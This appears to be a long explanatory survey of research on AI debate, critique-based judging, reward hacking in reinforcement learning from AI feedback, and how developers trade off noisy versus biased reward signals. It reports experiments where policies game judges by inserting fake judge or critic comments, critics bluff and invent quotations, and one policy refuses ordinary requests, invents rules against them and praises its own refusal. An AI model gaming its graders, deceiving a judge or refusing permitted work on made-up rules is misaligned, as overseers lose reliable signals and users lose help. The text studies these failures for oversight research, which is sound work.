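This result assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the debaters can compute anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human value judgments would change the count. Finding and checking the disputed step takes 23 bits, while the 20 million judgments measure a probability at that step.

When the disputed question has a clear answer, noise adds only a few to the number of judgments needed. If each judgment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. The number needed becomes enormous only when the debaters disagree about the exact probability that a human would say yes. It therefore seems sensible to design debates that end in clear questions, although this may not be possible for matters of taste or value.

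### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Both protocols still rely on an opponent who can tell which step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate, from *Avoiding Obfuscation*, removes that requirement. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

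Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Alice can only pick one at random, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 0.2. If the same thing happens at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.04, so Alice gains very little from a flaw she cannot locate.

The rewards depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent. In each round, the protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. The reward is

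Alice's reward = weight × direction × (implied answer − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said Bob's earlier probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob receives the opposite reward. For example, if Bob first gave a claim a 90% chance, Alice said that was too high, and Bob's new estimates imply 30%, Alice earns 0.6 times the weight on average. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the implied answer. The verdict enters the reward linearly, so fresh noise in it doesn't change the expected reward, but the published proofs treat the human's answers as fixed.

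Bob could try to hide a large error by splitting it into small errors across many subclaims. The protocol limits this by requiring arguments to be stable, meaning that if no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. Here ρ is the same as in the sensitivity measure above. The weight grows by a factor of ρ each round so that a late correction outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding that an error in the original had invalidated the main theorem.

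Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice who has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. If she is wrong on some share of questions, Bob can reduce her average reward by about the same share. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honesty can therefore gain her at most 1/256 per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful training signal after roughly ρᵈ debates, which is 64 here. That seems optimistic if the rewards are noisy. If their standard deviation is about 1, reducing the standard error to 1/256 takes about 65,000 debates.

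Bob's strategy can also require a lot of computation. The bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is 32,768 for five subclaims. The guarantee holds only on average over questions. The sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues covers the same class of arguments but works for every question, and its opponent does not have to estimate whether any subclaim is true.

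Neither protocol helps much with arguments that need every step to be right. Barnes raised this in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version, and did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Irving agreed, and said in another reply that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of one model. If Alice is the stronger model, she may be able to exploit errors in Bob's estimates that he cannot notice.

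## What debate training experiments show

Experiments that train models through debate use a much shorter game than the theory describes. One model writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested an earlier version, in which models were trained to argue for opposite answers to questions about long texts. Judges who read these debates became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They did not become more accurate when a single advocate was trained to persuade them. More recent experiments test whether debate also trains a model to produce better answers.

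### The Google DeepMind experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

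In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same policy also played the critic, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. In both setups, the judge voted eight times, and the solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the critic received the remaining share, so a vote of six to two for the solution gave it 0.75 and the critique 0.25. A third version rewarded solutions by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, to show roughly how much the policy could improve.

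| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on reference answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats solutions to the same problem as independent, though they tend to be right or wrong together, and it pools the runs, which hides the variation between them. Even the most favorable ordering, with all four debate runs peaking higher than all three baseline runs, would occur by chance one time in 35.

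The behaviour after the peak is probably more important. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. A developer without reference answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is hard to use. Debate took longer to reach its peak because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and because only about half of each batch trained the solutions.

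### Why eight votes did not stop reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer with debate. Improvement in the policy would explain little of the fall. If the judge's false-positive rate stayed at 0.2 and its false-negative rate at 0.1, the correlation would drop only from 0.70 to 0.68 as the share of correct answers rose from 65% to 75%.

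The baseline policy learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments after 30% of training, and nearly all did after 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Averaging eight votes does not correct this kind of mistake. Suppose an impersonating comment raises the judge's acceptance of a wrong answer from 20% to 90%. The eight-vote average then has a standard deviation of only 0.14 without the comment and 0.11 with it, so the policy gets a clear signal that the comment works. Kenton and colleagues did not vary the number of votes in the baseline, so it is unclear whether averaging made hacking faster or slower.

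A separate experiment shows that a judge can be exploited even when its scores contain no noise from sampling verdicts. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and selecting those the judge scored highest. The score was the judge's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no", which the team read directly from the model. On ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critique to each solution removed this effect.

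Training on more problems may not help much either. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their problems, the policy trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's reward carried over more easily. They infer that learning to convince the judge generalises better than learning mathematics, perhaps because the same trick for convincing the judge works on nearly every problem. If so, updates from different problems reinforce the trick, so a larger batch does not cancel it.

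### Pairwise comparisons

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept a wrong one. Instead, the policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a baseline with seven votes per solution, which used the same total number of judgments. This was a preliminary test without a separate validation set.

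The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, perhaps partly because it always had to pick a winner. Two independent solutions to a problem are both right or both wrong at least half the time, and the judge can then only reward some other feature, such as confident wording. Comparing two solutions can remove noise they share, but here it also seems to have strengthened the reward for persuasion.

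Asking the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, possibly because the format interfered with the policy's reasoning.

### Training one turn at a time

A debate's outcome depends on every turn, so a critic may win simply because the solution was wrong. To find out how much one turn contributed, Kenton and colleagues train each turn separately:

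1. They choose one turn at random.
2. They generate the turns before it once and keep them fixed.
3. They sample several versions of the chosen turn.
4. They continue each version to the end of the debate, sampling every later turn once, and collect the judge's votes.
5. They update the policy only on the chosen turn.

Suppose half of the solutions are right, and the critic's average reward is 0.8 against a wrong solution and 0.2 against a right one. If every critique addressed a different solution, this difference alone would add 0.09 to the variance of the critic's reward. Having all the critiques address the same solution, an application of common random numbers, removes that variance from comparisons between them. The remaining variance comes from the critiques themselves, any later turns and the judge's noise.

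The method reduces variance less for the solution, which comes before the critique. The sampled solutions all answer the same problem, but each receives only one critique. A correct solution can therefore lose to an unusually persuasive critique, and all eight votes will reflect that critique.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post about the work also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If nearly every solution loses, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, and the policy has little to learn from.

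The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its critiques pointed out real gaps, while in others it quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters to demand a rejection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly do not mind this, because a developer would deploy only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They worry, however, that a limit strict enough to prevent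 hacking may also suppress valid criticism.

A policy can improve even when its critic is dishonest. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work on mathematics in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Suppose such objections lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average update still points in the right direction, but it is only 15% as large as with a perfect judge. The concurrent study used easier problems, most of which its starting model could already solve, and a tight limit on reasoning length. These differences make it hard to tell why its judge deteriorated more than the one at Google DeepMind.

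Kenton and colleagues froze the model that wrote the solutions and trained only the critic, using reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

These two explanations call for different remedies. If a good critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 75%, the difference between two averages of eight votes has a standard error of 0.22, over four times the effect. More votes would make that improvement easier to detect, but they wouldn't help if the judge ignores the critique. Repeating the experiment with 32 votes per critique could help show which explanation is right.

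### Extra rounds for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than fifty words. The baseline policy hacked this judge much sooner. A critique slowed the decline in validation accuracy, and letting the policy reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone. Preliminary tests with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from the reply.

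The weakened judge with two extra turns started out less accurate than the ordinary judge with one, but its accuracy fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the initial accuracy. That fits the theory of noisy rewards, in which random errors at a constant rate slow learning, but errors that the policy can learn to cause may reverse it.

Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, made up quotations and claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. The policy replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it read both sides.

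Debate also worked in a mild test of misalignment. The team instructed the policy to give wrong final answers, and in some runs also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overcame the instruction to answer wrongly, with peak accuracy about as high as without it. With the weakened judge, the critic told to mislead kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, yet the solutions improved to a similar level. A model that had learned to deceive during training could be much harder to correct than one that was only instructed to deceive.

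### When a critique helps the judge

The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic worked no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic generally improved accuracy, while selecting the most damaging of many critiques made no significant difference. Selection can only find arguments that the untrained models already produce fairly often. The disagreement may arise because, over thousands of updates, a policy can learn tricks that are new to a frozen critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from selection.

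*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a judge's labels without training a policy. A stronger model wrote a solution, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed it for a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. For each kind of solution, F1 combines the share that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it applies that label.

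| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that included checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before training.

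Where the critic helped, it mainly corrected a bias in the judge, whose false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points while its false-negative rate barely changed. Adding more one-sided argument did not have this effect. With a second author who wrote and defended another solution, the F1 score rose from 69.5 to 71.7 in the larger Qwen pair, which was not a significant change, and fell from 69.4 to 63.8 in the smaller pair.

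Improving the judge can reduce the benefit of having a critic. In the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt reduced this benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the author reduced it to 3.3. In both cases, the benefit shrank mostly because the judge did better without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rebuttals did not help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary that adds results on mathematics, reaches the same conclusion about rebuttals. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a reply to the critic raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the author more room to think worked better than debate.

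### Critiques of critiques

Another approach is to have someone judge critiques of an answer instead of the answer itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Two people answered each question, two others compared those answers and gave their own, and a fifth read everything and gave a final answer.

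This takes five people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with two other methods that also take five people. One was a majority vote among five independent answers, and the other was a vote among three people who had each read the same two answers.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
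| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques beat the vote of five answers on every test, by 2 to 9 points. But on the last two tests, voting alone produced most of the improvement over a single answer. Judging critiques instead of voting on them added at most 4 points. With 64 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

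Wen and colleagues found that adding more levels of critique did not keep improving people's judgments of a model's work. On difficult mathematics questions, participants were right 44% of the time on their own. Their accuracy rose to 69% when they compared two solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and 70% when they also read its critiques, but fell to 66% when they also read critiques of those critiques. Models were worse than people at judging higher-order critiques. Wen and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these judgments.

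### More votes or more critiques

None of these experiments varied only the number of votes when training a policy. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes in all their main runs. Elasky and colleagues varied the judge's size and prompt, but not the number of verdicts. Arcadia Alignment repeated one experiment with eight sampled verdicts from a judge that reasoned before answering. Its conclusions about the critic held, but the reasoning and the sampling changed at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does vary the number of judges in a debate, along with their diversity and the rule for combining their verdicts.

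In debate, more critiques may be a better use of the budget than more votes on each critique. Suppose a solution is wrong and half of all critiques find the error. The judge accepts the solution 20% of the time when the critique finds the error and 80% of the time when it does not. A single vote on a given critique then has a variance of 0.16, and differences between critiques add 0.09. Averaging eight votes on one critique gives a reward with a variance of 0.11, most of it from the choice of critique. Averaging two votes on each of four critiques reduces this to about 0.04.

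The best split between critiques and votes depends on how much compute each takes. Under the allocation formula used for outputs and verdicts, the developer should collect one or two votes per critique if a critique takes as much compute as a vote, and about three if it takes five times as much. Critiques in these experiments were short, but the private reasoning behind them also takes compute.

In a follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the selection of solutions. Searching the same critiques for the most damaging one added little beyond averaging, except on programming questions with a reply to the critic. Because the judge's scores were exact probabilities, averaging helped by reducing the variation between critiques, which extra votes on a single critique would not have reduced.

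## When a steadier but biased signal is the better choice

More verdicts, critiques and human checks cost money, so at some point a developer may prefer a signal that is slightly biased but varies little. The usual example is a reward model, which learns from stored labels to predict the reward of new outputs. For a single measurement, the developer can choose between the signals with simple arithmetic. The choice is harder in training, because the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the biased signal overrates.

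### The trade for a single estimate

For an estimate that averages n independent judgments,

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose human labels are unbiased with a variance of 0.25, and a substitute has no noise but has a bias of 0.05. The substitute's mean squared error is 0.0025 however often the developer uses it. The average of n labels has a mean squared error of 0.25/n, so the substitute is more accurate when n is below 100. The two errors are equal when n is the variance divided by the squared bias, which would be 25 labels for a bias of 0.1 and 2,500 for a bias of 0.01.

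The developer needs this many labels for each quantity they measure. One hundred are enough for a policy's average quality, but measuring quality separately on each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000. The developer can also combine the two signals. With 100 labels, weighting their average and the substitute equally halves the error to 0.00125. The best weight depends on the size of the bias. A developer with enough human labels to measure the bias can instead remove it with a control variate.

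Averaging over outputs removes fresh noise but not bias, and a training run averages over many thousands of outputs, so random errors can do surprisingly little damage. Plesner and colleagues trained on unit-test results with different rates of random false positives and false negatives. The average test reward peaked at 0.892 when both rates were 5%, at 0.869 when both were 30%, and at 0.851 when both were 40%. Each setting had only one random seed, but a developer facing this kind of noise would have had little reason to accept a bias to remove it.

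### Why the bias grows during training

Suppose a reward model overrates one style of answer by 0.5, and 1% of the policy's outputs have that style. The average bias is 0.005, so an average of labels would be more accurate than the reward model only if it used more than 10,000 labels. If each update raises the odds of the style by 10%, about half the outputs have it after 48 updates. The average bias is then 0.25, and an average of just five labels would be more accurate than the reward model.

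The initial error rate poorly predicts this growth. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong sums that were close to the right answer, and training levelled off early. When the checker accepted only wrong sums on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse. The one-sided errors probably pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

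Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive how much human-rated quality improves when a developer shifts a policy slightly towards outputs with high scores from a substitute. The shift multiplies each output's probability by exp(t × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Its size is d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. For small shifts,

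gain ≈ A√d + Bd, with A = √2 · Cov(human rating, score) / (standard deviation of the score)

If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, A is about 0.71. B depends on how good the outputs with extreme scores are, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. With B = −0.5, a shift of d = 0.1 improves human ratings by 0.17, instead of the 0.22 expected from A alone. Two substitutes with the same correlation can have different values of B, so average agreement with humans does not determine how far a developer can safely optimise.

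Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from repeated human ratings on 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. The forecast with both terms was more accurate than one with A alone. But when they fine-tuned a model, the gain was only about half of what the idealised shift would give. They checked the formula only up to d = 0.1, and choosing the better of two outputs already corresponds to a shift of about 0.19. The formula is therefore useful for spotting trouble early in training, but not for predicting how a long run will end.

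### Replacing noisy rewards with learned ones

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned reward on four simulated robot tasks. They added random noise to the true reward, trained a network to predict the noisy reward, and used its predictions instead of the sampled rewards. They compared this method with the better of two baselines, measuring performance as the lead over a random policy. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, performance was 29% higher on average. At 0.4 it was 176% higher, though one task accounted for most of the improvement. Without noise, performance was lower on all four tasks, by 8% on average, because the predictions added error and there was no noise to smooth out.

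Their network kept learning from new rewards as the policy changed, but developers often train a language model's reward model in advance and then freeze it, so the errors caused by noisy labels remain. If the reward model effectively averages 100 labels for each kind of output, and the label variance is 0.25, its typical error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, the same as the biased substitute's error above. These errors would average out over many independent sets of labels, but a training run uses only one set.

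Banerjee and Gopalan (*Towards Reliable Alignment*, 2024) measured the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data. They partly trained a model based on Gemma-2B on about 50,000 preference pairs and attached nine more output layers. Then they trained all ten layers on the same pairs while keeping the rest of the network fixed. On four benchmark datasets, the variance among the ten scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. On this scale, a response that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88% of human comparisons.

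The score difference between preferred and rejected responses also varied among the models, so comparing outputs during training would not cancel the disagreement. Scoring an output again with the same model would not reveal it either, because each model gives an output the same score every time. But the experiment probably understates the persistent error. All ten models were trained on the same labels, so their scores differ only because of randomness in training, and an error that all ten learned from a wrong label would not show up as disagreement. Training each model on a separate sample of labels would reveal more of the label noise.

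Banerjee and Gopalan then trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, running each method four times with each reward model. A larger reward model scored the results. The starting policy averaged 0.19, and ordinary training raised this to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 across policies. A cautious method, which penalised changes more where the ten reward models disagreed, averaged only 0.22, with a variance of 0.012. Their theory predicts that the cautious method is less likely to end up worse than the starting policy. If the scores are roughly normal, however, these figures imply that the cautious method ended up worse 39% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary training.

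A learned preference model can also reduce variance without replacing the labels. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, change the loss that training minimises:

new loss = loss on human labels − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs

An auxiliary preference model supplies both predictions. If the unlabelled pairs come from the same policy as the labelled ones, the last two terms cancel in expectation, however bad the auxiliary model is. The gain comes from averaging over many unlabelled pairs. The theory predicts no gain for large samples if the main preference model is already correct, or if the policy always gives the same response to a prompt.

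On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's responses to those of direct preference optimization about 80% of the time. The gains on summarisation were modest, possibly because the policy that generated the new pairs differed from the one that generated the labelled summaries. Variance reduction may not explain all of the improvement on dialogue. In a test on film reviews where the main model was approximately correct, the new method also performed better, although the theory predicted no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because ordinary training had estimated the preferences poorly.

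### Picking the best of many outputs

The selection bias described earlier grows with the number of outputs a developer chooses from. If all the outputs are equally good and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the winning score is too high by about 1.5σ with 10 outputs and 2.5σ with 100. Selection still helps when the outputs differ in quality. If quality and error are both normal with equal variance, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average output is real, whatever the number of outputs.

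Picking the highest-scoring output is riskier when the scores of some outputs have much larger errors than others. Banerjee and Gopalan give an example with three options, in which the worst has the highest estimated reward because its estimate is the least certain. Such an error is more likely to turn up when there are more outputs to choose from. If 1% of outputs contain a flaw that always earns the top score, the highest-scoring of 10 outputs has the flaw about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 has it 63% of the time.

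A fresh verdict on the winner removes the selection bias due to verdict noise, but a frozen reward model would just give it the same score again. To find out whether the winner is good, the developer needs a human check or a scorer trained on different labels.

### Critics and the choice of λ

A critic is a model that predicts the final reward from the part of an output written so far. The training algorithm can use these predictions to give each token its own advantage, by comparing the prediction before the token with either the prediction just after it or the final reward. The second prediction is steadier but may be wrong. The final reward is unbiased but depends on all the later tokens and on the judge's noise.

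Generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), averages over both comparisons and all those in between:

advantage = (1 − λ) · (A₁ + λA₂ + λ²A₃ + …)

When the reward comes only at the end and the algorithm does not discount it, Aₖ is the critic's prediction k tokens later minus its prediction before the current token. If the output has ended by then, the final reward replaces the later prediction. With λ = 1, the algorithm uses the critic only as a baseline for the final reward, so the critic's mistakes add no bias. With λ = 0, it uses only the next prediction, and the result is biased unless the critic is accurate.

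The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.36 for a token 20 steps before the end. In the running example, this cuts the contribution of verdict noise from 0.16 to about 0.02. The weight is only 0.006 at 100 steps and almost zero at 1,000, so early tokens in a long chain of reasoning get nearly all their feedback from the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a version that raises λ for longer outputs, which gives the final reward more weight.

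A bad critic can ruin training. *VAPO* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO on long reasoning tasks produced very short outputs and worse performance. It attributes this to initializing the critic from a reward model, which serves a different purpose. Its remedies come from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). The developer first trains the critic on outputs from a fixed policy, then uses λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learns from actual rewards, and λ = 0.95 for the policy, so that it still gets steadier advantages.

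The best λ may also change during training. In simulated control tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that lower values sped up early progress, while values close to 1 gave better final performance. A developer could therefore start with a lower λ and raise it later, though these tasks are very different from training a language model.

### Reasoning judges and non-reasoning judges

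*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that score an output immediately with judges that reason first. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge, and its scores from 0 to 9 were the target. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used those judges to train policies. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A non-reasoning judge therefore gave essentially the same reward each time it scored the same output, while a reasoning judge's reward still depended on the reasoning it happened to sample.

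The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.86 | Kept rising |
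| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned only through reinforcement learning | 0.86 | Similar reward hacking |

Agreement on the fixed test set did not predict the outcome. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either.

The rising scores with reasoning judges were also misleading. In the roughly 100 outputs the team inspected, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge consistently refused the request, made up a rule against it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge still gave such outputs high scores after the team changed the judge's instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1 also preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's 89.6% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

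The smaller judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so the two may well have shared weaknesses. A developer who checks a policy with the model that taught the policy's judge could therefore miss reward hacking entirely.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict reward hacking before training. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim to be correct. For each, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it:

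exposure = outputs per update × share of outputs with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

With 256 outputs per update, a pattern that makes up 1% of outputs and fools the judge 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92. That was the lowest exposure of any pattern that the policy exploited in the main experiment.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rarely produced these patterns on its own, so the team added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The team then trained the policy in 36 runs, using seven different judges. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of those runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. The first one also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs, and was the most frequent in only two. In six more runs with two added patterns, exposure again predicted which one the policy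 exploited first.

The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The first judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the second.

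All the reward hacking occurred on hard problems, where the judge accepted few of the other answers in a group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each successful trick then received about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy problems.

Exposure did not fully predict later behavior. In three of four runs designed to separate exposure from the false-positive rate, a pattern that fooled the judge more often overtook the first pattern by the end of training. The experiment also lasted only 300 updates and covered only loopholes the team already knew about. In three runs without added patterns, the policy exploited nothing, but a more capable policy, or the same one trained for longer, might find other tricks.

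### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar tradeoff in supervised fine-tuning. They priced good labels at $1 each and weak labels, which came from a small language model, at $0.10 each. They trained Llama-3-8B on weak labels, then on good ones. The table gives the best mix for each budget, averaged over three question-answering tasks. The share of spending is calculated from the two prices.

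| Budget | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With a small budget, the model learns more from many weak labels than from a few good ones. As the budget grows, additional weak labels mostly contain the same errors, so the money is better spent on good labels. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra labelling cost.

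Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after fine-tuning on only ten examples, although its earlier training may have made the task unusually easy. Reinforcement learning probably also makes label quality more important relative to quantity. In these experiments, the model learned from a fixed set of mistakes in the weak labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can generate new outputs that lead to more labelling mistakes.

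### When to refresh labels, return to the unbiased signal or stop

The following procedure combines these results, though no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Measure the bias before training.** Compare the substitute with trusted labels on the policy's own outputs, and divide the label variance by the squared bias. If the budget covers more fresh labels than that for each quantity that matters, use the unbiased signal.

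2. **Look for loopholes.** Sample a few thousand outputs, estimate the exposure of every known trick, and fix the worst ones. Then search again. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that developers had trained to reject a set of known tricks. This prevented the collapses that those tricks had caused, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the judge up to 31% of the time.

3. **Keep checking during training.** At regular intervals, have people label about 400 randomly chosen outputs, and keep these labels out of training. If people and the substitute disagree on 10% of outputs, the average gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A gap that widens by 5 points between two checks is therefore unlikely to be chance.

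4. **Refresh the labels if the gap widens while human scores still rise.** The old labels describe outputs that the policy may no longer produce. Collect labels on its current outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. If the substitute is a judge, adding a critique may also help, as it did in the debate experiments.

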